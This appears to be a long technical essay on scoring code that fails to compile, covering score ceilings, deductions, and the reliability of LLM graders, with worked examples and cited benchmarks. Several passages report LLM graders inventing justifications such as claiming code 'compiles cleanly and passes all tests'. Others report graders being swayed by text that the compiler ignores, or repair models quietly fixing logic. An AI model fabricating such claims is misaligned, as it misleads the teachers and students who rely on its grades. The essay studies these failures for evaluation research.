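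This definition doesn't work if taken literally. Typing `/*` at the start of a Java file and `*/` at the end turns the whole file into a comment, which the compiler accepts. Unless the file already has comments of that kind, its distance is therefore never more than 4. Changing `new List` to `new ArrayList` takes five characters, so commenting out the student's entire program would count as a smaller repair. A usable measure has to rule out edits that discard the student's work. It also has to limit what a repair can add, as Takhar and Aggarwal did.

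The number of edits can also misrepresent the size of the mistake. The other hired candidate's program should remove the vowels from a text. With nine of its ten comparisons left out, it looks like this:

```java
public String vowel(String st) {
    String rev = "";
    for (int i = 0; i < st.length(); i++) {
        if (st.charAt(i) == "a") {
            rev = rev + "";
        } else {
            rev = rev + st.charAt(i);
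        }
        return rev;
    }
}
```

Java uses single quotes for a single character and double quotes for text, so every comparison is an error. Correcting all ten means replacing 20 quotation marks, although the candidate misunderstood only one rule. Counting repeated errors of the same kind once would be fairer. The 2024 AP guidelines similarly applied each penalty at most once per question.

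Another error is that the method can reach its end without returning anything. The obvious repair is to add a second `return rev;` after the loop. The code then compiles, but the original `return` still ends the method after one letter, so "hello" gives "h" instead of "hll". Moving the original line to after the loop gives a correct program. Both versions compile, so only a test or a careful reader would show which repair the candidate needed.

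Distance to a compiling version is of little use by itself. A program that does nothing useful may be one semicolon away from compiling, and the AP example with `G` and `g` has a distance of zero because it already compiles. The measure is more informative when the marker also tests the repaired program. The student with the missing semicolon would then have one edit and pass all four tests. The student who started from 0 would have no edits and pass three tests, and the function that always returns 0 would have no edits and pass one. Most teachers would probably rank the three in that order.

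The evidence for this approach is limited. On the programs that Takhar and Aggarwal could repair, grades based on the repaired code had an average correlation of 0.73 with the experts' grades, compared with 0.69 for grades based on the relaxed reading. This suggests that repair is worthwhile, although it did better on only three of the five tasks. They also found that test results were much less useful for repaired programs than for programs that had compiled from the start, because the repairs did not fix errors in logic.

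A language model might fix more than the compile errors. If it also made the bracket program reject `(])`, the candidate would get credit for the model's work. A marker can catch this by comparing the repaired program with the original and rejecting any edit that changes the logic.

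## The argument for a score ceiling

The proposal in *The Compliance Paradox* fits on one line. If the compiler rejects a submission x, then

f(x, r) ≤ κ, with κ far below 100.

Code that cannot compile has a "theoretical ceiling on quality", so a sound grader should never put it near the top of the scale. It doesn't have to score zero, though, because it may still work as pseudocode, meaning an algorithm written without strict attention to a language's grammar, and its logic may deserve partial credit.

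The paper gives no value for κ and specifies only that a score must be "significantly" above κ to count as evidence against the grader. For a related problem, the same appendix treats a rise of less than 15 points between two scores as random variation. If that margin applied here, a score of 50 for broken code would be a clear violation with κ at 10 but would fall within the margin with κ at 40, even though both values of κ are far below 100.

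For a score above κ to be a mistake, four things have to be true:

1. The compile check is right about the submission.
2. The rubric reserves the points above κ for code that runs.
3. The grader received that same rubric.
4. Somebody fixed κ before seeing the scores.

### Whether the check is right

A missing library or a wrong file name can make sound code fail, so the compile-and-test check needs testing before anyone uses it to cap a score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 programming tasks whose graders are tested this way. A task's build fails unless the reference solution scores exactly 1.0 and both the untouched project and a change that adds only a comment score 0. For 35 of the tasks, the grader must also accept valid solutions that differ from the author's.

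A teacher could do the same on a small scale by compiling the reference solution, the starter code and a couple of unusual but valid answers, which may need libraries that the reference solution doesn't.

The compiler and the grader should also receive the same text, which is easy to get wrong with model-written code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts on Python answers with a syntax check and with tests. Python's parser received only the code that a program had extracted from each answer, while the grader received the full answer, sometimes shortened to fit. If an extractor drops a line, a high score may be correct for the program the grader received even though the extracted code fails to parse.

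The marker also has to decide how much code one failure should cap. The exam with the cricket method asked for seven methods in one Java program, worth 35 marks in total. One bad line stops the whole program from compiling, so a ceiling of 40% on the program would limit the student to 14 marks even if the other six methods were perfect. A marker could avoid this by compiling each method alongside correct versions of the others and capping only the methods that fail.

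### κ comes from the rubric

A compiler's output contains no marks. To get from a failed compile to a ceiling, someone has to go through the rubric and decide which criteria a program can meet without running. The ceiling is the sum of their points:

κ = Σ wᵢ, over the criteria i that code can meet without running,

where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i. The five-part rubric in *The Compliance Paradox*, with 60 of its 100 points for correctness and 30 for time and space complexity (speed and the use of memory), supports at least three ceilings.

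| What needs running code | What broken code can still earn | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Format, time and space: 10 + 15 + 15 | 40 |
| Correctness and complexity | Format: 10 | 10 |
| Nothing, because the marker forgives syntax | All five criteria | 100 |

The case for 40 is that a reader can judge efficiency from the code alone. A function that finds the largest number with one loop takes time proportional to the length of the list, even if it is missing a semicolon. The case for 10 is that speed is worth little in a program that produces no answers. The case for 100 comes from the rubric's wording, which describes general correctness as "Logic handles standard inputs". A program's logic can handle an input even when a typo keeps the program from running.

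So the same compile error can lead to a ceiling of 10, 40 or 100. The compiler determines only whether the ceiling applies.

Small changes in the wording of the criteria can change κ. *Generative AI for Programming Education* (2023), which tested GPT-4 and an earlier ChatGPT model as graders, uses the same five criteria and point values, but it awards the 30 points for general correctness if the program "outputs the correct results for most of the inputs". A program that doesn't compile outputs nothing, so it can't earn those points, and the ceiling can't be 100 under this wording.

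However, a grader that followed the edge-case rule literally could go above a ceiling of 40 without making a mistake. The rule tells the marker to start from 30 points and subtract 10 for each type of edge case that fails. If a problem has only one type, a program that outputs nothing loses 10 points and keeps 20, which raises κ from 40 to 60. With two types, κ is 50. This was probably not intended.

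The rubric for the cricket method implies no ceiling below full marks, because a marker can find each of its nine steps by reading the code. So the human graders' 8 out of 9 is legitimate under their rubric, even though it exceeds any κ far below 100. The example comes from one of the four collections that supplied the submissions for *The Compliance Paradox*. That collection also contains 25 programs, one for each algorithm problem, that Pathak and colleagues chose because they fail to compile, and human graders marked those step by step too. A single low ceiling for the whole corpus would conflict with how some of its submissions were meant to be marked.

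There is also a middle course between keeping all the correctness points and removing them all. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, study rubrics in which one criterion depends on another, as credit for using evidence depends on the facts being right. Simply adding up the points gives credit for the dependent criterion even when the condition behind it has failed. Their method multiplies that credit by a retention factor λ between 0 and 1. If compiling is the condition and the two correctness criteria depend on it, the most that broken code can score is

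40 + 60λ.

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary total of 100, and at λ = 0 it is the ceiling of 40. The paper uses 0.2 for strong dependencies and 0.6 for weak ones, which would give 52 and 76.

In their experiments, removing all the dependent credit did worse than ignoring the dependency. They trained small models on rewards calculated in different ways and tested them on health, writing and legal tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 66.4 with simple addition, which ignores the dependency, 64.0 with full removal and 72.6 with their own method. A second model showed the same pattern. They argue that full removal is brittle when the model judging the condition makes mistakes. A compiler makes far fewer mistakes, so these results are only weak evidence against a hard ceiling for code. They are more relevant when the environment is in doubt.

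### The grader's copy of the rubric

Deriving κ = 40 from a rubric is fair only if the grader was told that correctness points require running code. *The Compliance Paradox* prints part of the grader's prompt, which describes the model as a strict programming evaluator, lists the five criteria with a few words on each, and gives a template for the answer. The printed part doesn't mention compiling or a ceiling.

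Suppose this grader awards 100 to the function with the missing semicolon, on the grounds that its logic handles both ordinary inputs and edge cases. It has applied the criteria as written. A marker who would give 40 is using a stricter rubric, so the 60-point gap reflects a disagreement about the rules. Adding a sentence to the prompt to say that code earns nothing for correctness if it doesn't compile would remove the ambiguity.

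It matters when κ is chosen, because the number of violations depends on it. Suppose six submissions fail to compile and the grader gives them 20, 35, 45, 55, 70 and 85. All six are violations if κ is 10, four if it is 40, and two if it is 60. Someone who chose κ after seeing these scores could make the grader look either very unreliable or fairly reliable. The risk is much smaller when κ is a sum of points that anyone can recalculate from the rubric, but someone still has to write down beforehand which criteria require code that runs.

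Another way to set κ would be to use the highest mark that experts give to code that fails to compile. In *The Compliance Paradox*, human annotators checked 500 of the model's grades, and the correlation between those grades and their assessments was 0.92. The appendix reports only this overall correlation, with no breakdown for code that fails to compile, so it doesn't show the highest mark experts thought such code deserved. The overall correlation could be high even if the model and the experts disagreed about the small share of programs that don't compile.

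### Ceiling, deduction and multiplication

Capping the score is one of several ways to make a failed compile count. A marker could also subtract a fixed number of points or multiply the raw score by a factor:

- ceiling: min(f, κ)
- deduction: max(f − d, 0)
- multiplication: m × f

For a fair comparison, all three must turn a raw score of 100 into 40, so κ = 40, d = 60 and m = 0.4. The three submissions below all attempt the function that finds the largest number, and none compiles. The raw scores come from a grader that is lenient about syntax.

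| Submission | Raw score | Ceiling of 40 | Deduct 60 | Multiply by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, one semicolon missing | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Starts from 0, so it fails on negative numbers, and lacks a bracket | 70 | 40 | 10 | 28 |
| A heading and an unfinished loop | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 |

The ceiling turns every raw score from 40 to 100 into 40, so the student with the right method gets the same mark as the student whose method fails on negative numbers. Deduction keeps the 30-point gap between those two students, but it turns every raw score of 60 or less into zero. Multiplication creates no ties, but it shrinks every gap to 40% of its size.

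A smaller deduction of 10 points would give 90, 60 and 15, which preserves every gap. But then a program that can't run would get 90, and the marker would lose the protection the ceiling was meant to provide.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) shows the same kind of tie in a training reward, where each fault lowers the reward until the total penalty reaches a limit and further faults leave the reward unchanged. At their most severe settings, the three methods give the same result. The reward in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, subtracts 1 for each mandatory criterion that fails and never goes below zero. Since the score before the penalty is at most 1, a single failure always gives zero, just as multiplying by 0 or setting κ = 0 would.

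A score ceiling can allow for one partial failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if one essential criterion scores below half or if two are only partly met. The rule is meant to stop good work on additional criteria from making up for failures on essential ones. A compile check can't distinguish degrees of failure unless someone adds a measure of how much repair the code needs.

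The right choice also depends on what the raw score already includes. Suppose a stricter grader withholds the correctness points because of the missing bracket in the second submission and gives 40. The ceiling leaves that score unchanged, but multiplication cuts it to 16 and deduction cuts it to 0, so the student is penalized twice for the same fault. Those two methods are suitable only if the grader ignored the compile error, and it is hard to be sure that an LLM grader ignored it.

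Capping the total can give a different score from withholding the points that need running code. Suppose a fourth student sorts a copy of the list and returns the last number, but misspells a name. The method is right but wastes time and memory, so the raw score might be 70, with 10 for format, 60 for correctness and nothing for complexity. The ceiling reduces this to 40, while withholding the correctness points reduces it to 10. The difference arises because the cap lets the student keep 30 correctness points in place of the 30 points that the rubric reserved for efficiency.

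A total can also stay under the ceiling while including points it shouldn't. For example, a score of 35 is under a ceiling of 40 even if it consists of 5 points for format and 30 for correctness, which the ceiling was meant to exclude. When a grader scores each criterion separately, as the one in *The Compliance Paradox* does, capping each criterion is more precise.

### One missing semicolon

Under any ceiling, code with a raw score f above κ loses f − κ points if it doesn't compile, so better work loses more. With κ = 40, the student with the right method loses 60 points for one semicolon, the student who started from 0 loses 30 for the bracket, and the one with the unfinished loop loses nothing.

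Even so, a ceiling is the most lenient of the three methods when they share the same top mark, since no raw score ends up higher under the other two. Multiplying by 0.4 takes 60, 42 and 15 points from the three students, and deducting 60 takes 60, 60 and 25.

Some university courses accept an even larger jump. East Carolina University's *Notes on Grading of Programming Assignments* give a score of 0 to a program that doesn't compile, "no matter how small the error is". The instructor reasons that the student has clearly never tested the program. The zero is therefore a penalty for not testing, which is fair only if students had a compiler.

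UMBC's *Project Grading Guidelines*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, set an explicit ceiling of 65%, with bands below it:

| Mark | State of a project that doesn't compile or run |
|---|---|
| 56–65 | Removing one or two minor bugs would fix it |
| 46–55 | Significant progress, but it needs a major rewrite |
| 36–45 | Not much progress |
| 0–35 | Barely started |

The grader avoids most of the ties by using a second, shorter scale instead of marking the project on the ordinary scale and cutting off the top. The student with the missing semicolon would get around 65, and the student with the unfinished loop would probably get less than 36. However, a person has to decide how serious the remaining bugs are, which the guidelines describe as a judgment call. An LLM grader using these bands could still be wrong by dozens of points while staying under the ceiling.

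Even with the 65% ceiling, a broken project can score higher than a working one. A project that compiles but lacks most of its features gets an F, while a broken project can get up to 65%, which is a D on the usual American scale.

Announcing the ceiling in advance changes what students hand in. UMBC advises them to keep a version that compiles, and to submit the last one that runs if the newest is still broken at the final deadline. Before that deadline, they can take an extra day for a 10% penalty, which is worthwhile for someone whose nearly perfect project would otherwise get 65. Keeping a working version is a good professional habit, but a student who follows the advice may submit an older program with a worse method, and the marker never sees the better one.

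### When a ceiling is worth having

A ceiling is easy to state and requires no model, training data or estimate of how badly the code is broken. A student who disputes the result can check it using the compiler's output and the published value of κ.

It also has a mathematical advantage over the other two methods. Let s be the mark that the submission deserves. If s ≤ κ, capping the grader's score can never move it further from s. When f is at or below κ, nothing changes. When f is above κ, the cap moves the score down towards s and stops before passing it, so

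|min(f, κ) − s| ≤ |f − s|.

Deduction and multiplication lack this property because both can make a correct grade of 40% much lower. The guarantee also fails for the ceiling if s is greater than κ. If the cricket method deserves 89%, a ceiling of 40% turns an accurate grade into one that is 49 percentage points too low. The ceiling's reliability therefore depends on correctly deciding which points need running code.

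When the purpose is to get code that runs, the decision to set a score ceiling is easy, and the ceiling can prevent large errors. One model in Fetanat's study produced invalid Python in 66.9% of its 53,888 answers, for reasons that remain unknown. Nearly all the faults were stray closing brackets. The grader, Qwen-2.5-72B, approved 60.56% of the invalid answers and 83.35% of the valid ones. Across all three models, none of the 70,239 invalid answers passed the tests.

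Someone deciding whether a model can write working programs should not forgive a stray bracket, though a teacher might. Fetanat also tried counting an approval only if the code parses, which is the yes-or-no equivalent of a ceiling of zero. This lowered the approval rate by 40.51 percentage points for the damaged model and by 0.19 points for the base model, which rarely wrote invalid code. Qwen-2.5-72B is a fairly old grader, and stronger ones may notice more stray brackets, but the check takes so little compute that it is worth keeping either way.

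A ceiling of 40 also removes the points that early LLM graders judged least accurately. In *Generative AI for Programming Education*, GPT-4 marked buggy student programs with the five-part rubric. Its marks differed from a human evaluator's by an average of 8.4 points for general correctness and 11.0 for edge cases, each out of 30. For format, time and space, the average difference was at most 3.3. These averages include marks that were too low as well as too high, and a ceiling can't correct the low ones.

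Vrdoljak and colleagues provide figures on how a ceiling works at scale, although theirs covers more than compiling. Each task's author can mark some criteria as essential. If a submission fails one of these, its score is

min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κₜ),

where cᵢ is the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and κₜ is the ceiling for that task, for example 0.60. Without it, a change that lacked an essential property could still score well on everything else. Some tasks also have conditions that give zero if they fail, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched.

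Seven models made 3,495 scored attempts. The ceiling lowered the scores of 274 of them (7.8%), by an average of 0.21 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. A second rule gave another 80 attempts zero. Without either rule, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, would have gained 3.7 percentage points, more than any other model, and the ranking would have stayed the same. Language models judged less than 1% of the total weight in this benchmark, so the ceiling corrects almost no misreadings by graders. It mainly stops partial credit from hiding a failure that a project's maintainer would not accept.

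## What a score above the ceiling shows

Suppose a submission doesn't compile and its ceiling, κ, is 40, but the grader gives it 92. *The Compliance Paradox* calls a score so far above κ "definitive, deterministic evidence" of decoupling, meaning that something other than the code determines the score. The paper also says that checking scores against κ separates hallucination from "legitimate pedagogical leniency".

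The compile check is deterministic, but the conclusion depends on more than the check. A violation brings together three claims:

- The submission deserves 92.
- The submission does not compile in the environment it was meant for.
- Code that does not compile deserves at most 40.

At least one of these is false. The violation doesn't show which one or, if the score is wrong, how the grader arrived at it. A larger gap doesn't show either of these, since the cricket method received 89% under a rubric that marked each step.

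Testing for decoupling also takes at least two scores, and a score above the ceiling is only one. If a grader has stopped judging the code, its score should stay much the same when the code gets much better or worse, so that f(x, r) ≈ f(x′, r) for very different programs x and x′.

### Six explanations for the same score

Hallucinated grading means basing a score or justification on properties the submission does not have. A score of 92 can result from this or from other causes.

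| Explanation | How the score comes about | Hallucinated grading? |
|---|---|---|
| The grader missed the error | It gives credit for correct output, assuming that the code runs | Yes, in a mild form |
| The grader saw the error and forgave it | It treats a missing semicolon as a slip and marks the logic | No |
| The grader invented a property | It gives credit for passing tests that nobody ran, or for a step that isn't in the code | Yes |
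| Text in the submission swayed the grader | Wording that has no effect on the program raises the score | Only if the grader also credits the code with something it lacks |
| The check was wrong | The code compiles once someone installs a missing library | No |
| κ was too low | The rubric gives most of its points for things a reader can judge in broken code | No |

The missed error is a borderline case. It fits the definition because the score depends on the program running, and the program doesn't run. But the grader may have read every other line accurately, and including the error in its input may be enough to correct the score. An invented property is harder to correct. If a grader gives credit for a check for empty lists that isn't in the code, that credit will still be wrong after someone adds the missing semicolon.

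More than one explanation can apply to the same score. A grader might deduct nothing for a missing bracket and also miss an error in the logic.

### Telling them apart

| To decide between | Do this | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong check and a real compile error | Rebuild the code with another toolchain | If it compiles, suspect the check |
| A ceiling that is too low and a score that is too high | Read the points for each criterion | If none of the points require running code, κ is too low |
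| Swaying text and every other cause | Regrade without the text that the compiler ignores | If the score falls, the text had an effect |
| A missed error and a forgiven one | Show the grader the compiler's message and regrade | If the score falls, the grader had probably missed the error |
| An error that cost nothing and one that cost a few points | Repair the code minimally and regrade | If the score rises, the grader had deducted something |
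| An invented property and a missed or forgiven error | Run the repaired code on tests | If it fails, the grader gave credit for something the code doesn't do |

Rebuilding with a second toolchain comes first because it takes little effort and can make further checks unnecessary. For example, code that omits `<cstdint>` may fail to build only under newer versions of GCC. A successful rebuild is weak evidence, though, if the second toolchain doesn't meet the assignment's instructions.

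Opening the file is also worthwhile, because a submission labelled "compile error" may contain no usable program. In *CodeJudge-Eval*, a benchmark that uses models as judges of code, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) removed 134 items labelled as compile errors after finding that they contained no code. An empty file would be the clearest case for the ceiling argument. If the grader also received the empty file, a score of 92 could not be credit for the program's logic, because there is none.

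The points for each criterion are supposed to show what the grader rewarded, but they may not be separate judgments. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of LLM grading in an undergraduate software engineering course, found that the scores for different criteria largely reflected a single underlying quality. A grader may therefore award 30 out of 30 for edge cases because it rates the code highly overall, without assessing how the code handles them.

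Removing text can also mislead, because honest comments help a grader understand code. If the score falls, the text affected it, but that doesn't prove anyone meant to manipulate the grader.

Showing the grader the compiler's message distinguishes an error it missed from one it forgave only if the instructions about syntax stay the same. Otherwise a lenient grader may take the message as a hint to be stricter. The grader's written explanation is a poor substitute for this test. *RepoDebug* (2025), a benchmark of debugging in large projects, found that models sometimes fix an error even when they fail to name its type or line. So a grader that doesn't mention a missing semicolon may have filled it in while reading.

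The repair has to be small, or the second grade will be for a different program. The repair rubric in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* is a useful standard. Under it, a repair that compiles but adds helper functions or reformats code unnecessarily gets 3 points out of 4. *RepoDebug* found models editing code unrelated to the error, so someone should compare the two versions line by line.

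A model can make the repair from the compiler's messages. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, access to a compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The models had five attempts with the compiler and only one without it, so the messages don't account for the whole gain. The models also struggled when a message contained several errors, and a minimal repair is hardest to define for the programs that produce such messages.

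Scores can change between runs on identical code, so each version needs several grades. A single change from 92 to 95 after a repair means very little.

### A score of 92 under a ceiling of 40

The rubric gives 60 points for correctness and 40 for format, time and memory. Suppose the grader knows that only code that runs can earn correctness points, so κ is 40. A score of 92 must include at least 52 correctness points, because the other criteria total only 40. Suppose the breakdown is 8 for format, 12 for time, 12 for memory, and the full 30 each for ordinary inputs and edge cases.

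The submission is the function that starts from `int best = a.at(0)` but lacks a semicolon. Two compilers reject it, which confirms the result of the compile check. Under the rubric, it should score 8 + 12 + 12 = 32, so the grader's score is 60 points too high.

Once someone adds the missing semicolon, the function passes all four tests, and the grader gives the repaired version 92 again. The 60 correctness points therefore accurately describe a program one character away from the student's. The grader either missed the error or didn't penalize it, and regrading the original code with the compiler's message included should show which. If the score falls to 32, the grader had probably missed the error. If it stays at 92, the grader is probably not deducting points for syntax errors, against its instructions. The student's mark should be 32 in both cases, but there is no sign that the grader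 gave credit for logic that wasn't in the student's code.

The justification could still be false. If the grader only read the code and wrote that the function "compiles cleanly and passes all tests", it made up both results, even though the repaired function does pass.

Suppose the submission starts from `int best = 0` and lacks a bracket, and the grader gives it the same 92 with the same breakdown. After someone adds the bracket, the function passes three tests but returns 0 for (−5, −2, −8). If lists of negative numbers are the only edge case, the 30 edge-case points have no basis, with or without the bracket.

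| Way of marking the second submission | Score |
|---|---|
| The grader's score | 92 |
| Forgive the bracket, withhold the edge-case points | 62 |
| Withhold all correctness points | 32 |

Half of the 60-point error comes from the logic and half from the compile error. Telling the grader about the bracket might correct only the half from the compile error.

A failed test alone doesn't prove that the grader made something up. If the grader wrote that the function "starts from the first element, so negative numbers work", it described a line that isn't there. If it wrote only that the logic is sound, it may just have overlooked the starting value of 0. To check whether the grader was still judging the code, a teacher could delete the loop and have it grade what is left. Another 92 would be much better evidence than the first that the score doesn't depend on the code.

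### Spotting compile errors by reading

A missed error is more plausible if models are bad at finding compile errors, and early results were poor. In *CodeJudge-Eval*, models read 1,860 Python solutions, 172 of which Python's syntax check had rejected. In the easiest version of the task, they labeled each one "accepted", "compile error" or "not accepted".

Zhao and colleagues recommend judging the models by macro F1, which gives each answer equal weight however rare it is. Without examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 50.8 out of 100. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time but had a macro F1 of only 38.2. A model that always chose "not accepted" would have been right 81.2% of the time, with a macro F1 of 29.9. GPT-4o must therefore have done badly on at least one of the two rarer answers, though the benchmark doesn't score compile errors separately.

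Newer models do much better when the question is specifically about compiling. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,000 C snippets of 4 to 25 lines. Each snippet had up to five on/off settings that determine which lines the compiler includes. The model had to predict whether any combination of settings would fail to compile, and the researchers compiled every combination to get the correct answer.

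| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with a compile error that the model caught | 2,597 of 2,665 (97.4%) | 190 of 190 |
| Snippets without one that the model wrongly flagged | 226 of 2,335 (9.7%) | 20 of 167 (12.0%) |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with public weights, mostly missed basic syntax and declaration errors. One snippet had `int *p = 0; p = "str";` outside any function, where C allows declarations but not assignment statements, and the model reported no error.

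The model's false alarms came almost entirely from code that compiles with a warning. It classified 217 of 309 snippets as broken when their only problem was defining the same macro twice. A system that used this model to decide when to apply the ceiling would wrongly cap the scores of all 217, although a compiler can check whether code compiles with very little compute.

Another model generated the snippets, and they follow only 45 templates. Every snippet that compiles contains a `#define` line and no broken snippet does, so a model could have scored perfectly by looking for `#define`. Gheyi and colleagues added and removed such lines in 200 snippets and found no evidence that GPT-OSS-20B relied on them. They also gave Codex-GPT5.5 100 files from real projects such as BusyBox and OpenSSL, and it found the known fault in 94. All 100 files had a fault, so this result doesn't include a false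 alarm rate.

The prompts in these experiments asked for compile errors. A grader with five criteria to score may not be told to look for them, and Fetanat's grader approved most of the answers that Python could not parse. That a model can find an error when asked is therefore weak evidence that it noticed the error while grading. With current models and short programs, though, there is at least as much reason to suspect that the grader noticed the error and excused it as that it missed it.

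The models were also good at repair. GPT-OSS-20B produced a version that compiled under every setting for 72.4% of the broken snippets, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so for 95.8% of its sample. These figures measure only whether the code compiles, so the line-by-line comparison is still necessary.

### Invented reasons

Invention may be a less common cause of high marks than the ceiling argument suggests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each of eight models, using the models' written reasons to work out what had gone wrong. The models are now old, and the best of them was GPT-4-turbo.

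| Verdict | Main causes |
|---|---|
| Wrong code accepted | Missed faulty behaviour (37%), lacked context from the rest of the project (32%), ambiguous requirements (27%) |
| Correct code rejected | Invented something about the code (33%), misunderstood a statement (19%) |

The inventions included criticism of statements that weren't in the function and complaints that features were missing when they were there. They were the leading cause of verdicts that were too harsh. A ceiling violation is a score that is too high, so it is more like a false acceptance, and the leading cause of those was an overlooked fault. The falsely accepted functions failed tests but may have compiled, so the shares may differ for code that doesn't compile. The shares are still a good reason not to treat invention as the default explanation for a ceiling violation.

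Other studies also describe fabrications that make a grader harsher. In *Open, Small, Rigmarole* (2025), the small model Llama 3.2 3B told students that they were missing a semicolon right after `if` or `while`, and then "corrected" the code. In Java, a semicolon there separates the statement from its body, so a student who took the advice would break a working program. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models often justified false rejections with confident explanations that relied on constraints the task never stated.

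A grader can also give the right score for false reasons, which no ceiling will reveal. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave models programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow, some with a small deliberate fault such as a reversed sign. The models could run the code before giving a final verdict, and a stronger model then checked the reasons behind each correct verdict of "invalid".

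With its longer thinking setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash made false claims about the code in 21% of these justifications and missed every real fault in 31%. In one case, with thinking turned off, it correctly identified that the simulation was producing meaningless values but attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed. That calculation was correct, and the actual fault, a reversed sign, was elsewhere. Gemini 3.7 Flash made false claims in only 3.2% to 4.9% of its justifications and always identified at least one faulty line.

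The rate for the older model may be somewhat too high. A human expert checked 20 justifications, ten from each model. The checking model had flagged false claims in six of the ten from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the expert found them in four. Neither check found any in the ten from Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) also reports that a manual spot-check of Grok's feedback found no factual errors, although the students had submitted reports on their reading, not code. Invented reasons seem to be getting rarer, at least on tasks like these.

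Requiring evidence that a machine can check is a more direct way to test a justification. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to support its criticism of a program with a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Training raised the share of incorrect programs for which the model found a counterexample from 40.61% to 62.67%. This could help with a ceiling violation when the assignment has no tests. After someone repairs the code, a second model can search for an input on which it fails. A confirmed failure would show that the grader gave too much credit for correctness, while an unsuccessful search would leave the question open.

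### The evidence in *The Compliance Paradox*

The main experiment in *The Compliance Paradox* compares a model's score for a submission with its score for an altered copy that should behave identically. It shows that text the compiler ignores can change the score, sometimes by a lot. This is better evidence of decoupling than a ceiling violation could be. The program is the same in both versions, so leniency about syntax or a badly chosen κ can't easily explain why one gets a much higher score.

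The ceiling adds nothing to that result, because it applies only to code that doesn't compile and the paper requires every altered submission to compile. However, the paper's limitations section says that a strict compile check might reject some of the altered code, particularly in C++. Any such submission would have failed to meet the paper's requirement, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

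It nevertheless concludes that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1 "frequently award full marks (100/100) to code that fails to compile". Its basis for this is that both models score above 48 on a severity index. For each submission, let a be the model's score for the original and b its score for the altered copy. The severity is

min(100, w(b − a)),

where w is 3 if the score rises from below the pass mark of 50 to 50 or above, and 1 otherwise. The index is the average severity over all submissions. The threefold weight reflects the greater harm of passing a student who should have failed.

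Neither a nor b is a compile result, and both come from the same model. A high index doesn't require full marks either. These invented classes, in which every submission gets the same pair of scores, all have an index of at least 50:

| Original score | Altered score | Severity | Full marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 62 | 17 × 3 = 51 | No |
| 50 | 100 | 50 × 1 = 50 | Yes, for code that had already passed |
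| 40 | 74 | 34 × 3 = 102, capped at 100 | No |

All the code in these classes may have compiled. DeepSeek-V3.2's average across four programming languages is 51.0, the same as in the first row, and Llama-3.1-8B's is 48.4. These averages show serious grade inflation, and the models may well have given full marks to some very poor code, but the averages don't show whether any of the code compiled.

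To support the claim about broken code, the paper would need the share of non-compiling submissions that score above κ:

violation rate = (submissions with C(x, e) = reject and f(x, r) > κ) ÷ (submissions with C(x, e) = reject).

It reports neither count. The 25 non-compiling programs from Pathak and colleagues could have supplied some data, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for them.

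Fetanat's approval rate for invalid Python is a violation rate of this kind, except that it counts approvals instead of scores above κ. The rate doesn't show whether the grader missed the stray brackets or detected them but approved the code anyway, or whether some of the answers also had wrong logic. Deleting the brackets and running the tests would show how many of the approved answers had working logic.

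## Test results as a check on graders, and errors in the tests

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 submissions, of which 100 don't compile, 300 compile but give wrong answers, and 600 are correct. The grader scores 20 of the 100 that don't compile above κ, a violation rate of 20%. This rate doesn't determine how many of the 300 other wrong programs it accepts. The number would be 60 if the rate were the same, but it could be much lower or higher.

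| False acceptance rate among the 300 | Wrong programs accepted | Violations among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 20 |
| 20% | 60 | 20 |
| 60% | 180 | 20 |

With 20 violations in 100, the grader's rate for similar non-compiling code is probably between 13% and 29%. A bigger problem than sample size is that this rate may not apply to the 300 programs, none of which has the kind of fault found in the 100. The grader might accept a larger share of the 300, because a missing semicolon is visible on one line, whereas noticing that a function returns 0 for a list of negative numbers requires working through an example. It might also accept a smaller share, because some of the 20 high scores may reflect deliberate leniency about syntax, and a wrong answer is harder to excuse as a slip.

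Graders' miss rates can differ even between two kinds of fault in the same designs. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on circuits written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Each model judged two faulty versions of each of 42 designs. One version had a real mistake, made by a model that had tried to write the circuit, and the other had a small artificial change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the real mistake in 28 of 504 judgments (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). A test with only artificial faults would therefore have given a miss rate about a third of the rate for real mistakes.

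The violation rate also doesn't measure false rejections, because none of the 100 programs works as it stands. Somebody has to run the other 900 to find out how the grader treats them.

### Tests that never ran

Running the programs helps only if the tests work. The MBPP programs with indentation errors came from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, in which Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen released pairs from three collections, along with tests. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag found that the MBPP tests had never run. For the function that finds the largest number, a test file with the same fault would look like this:

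```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([3, 9, 4]) == 9
    assert candidate([7]) == 7
    assert candidate([-5, -2, -8]) == -2
```

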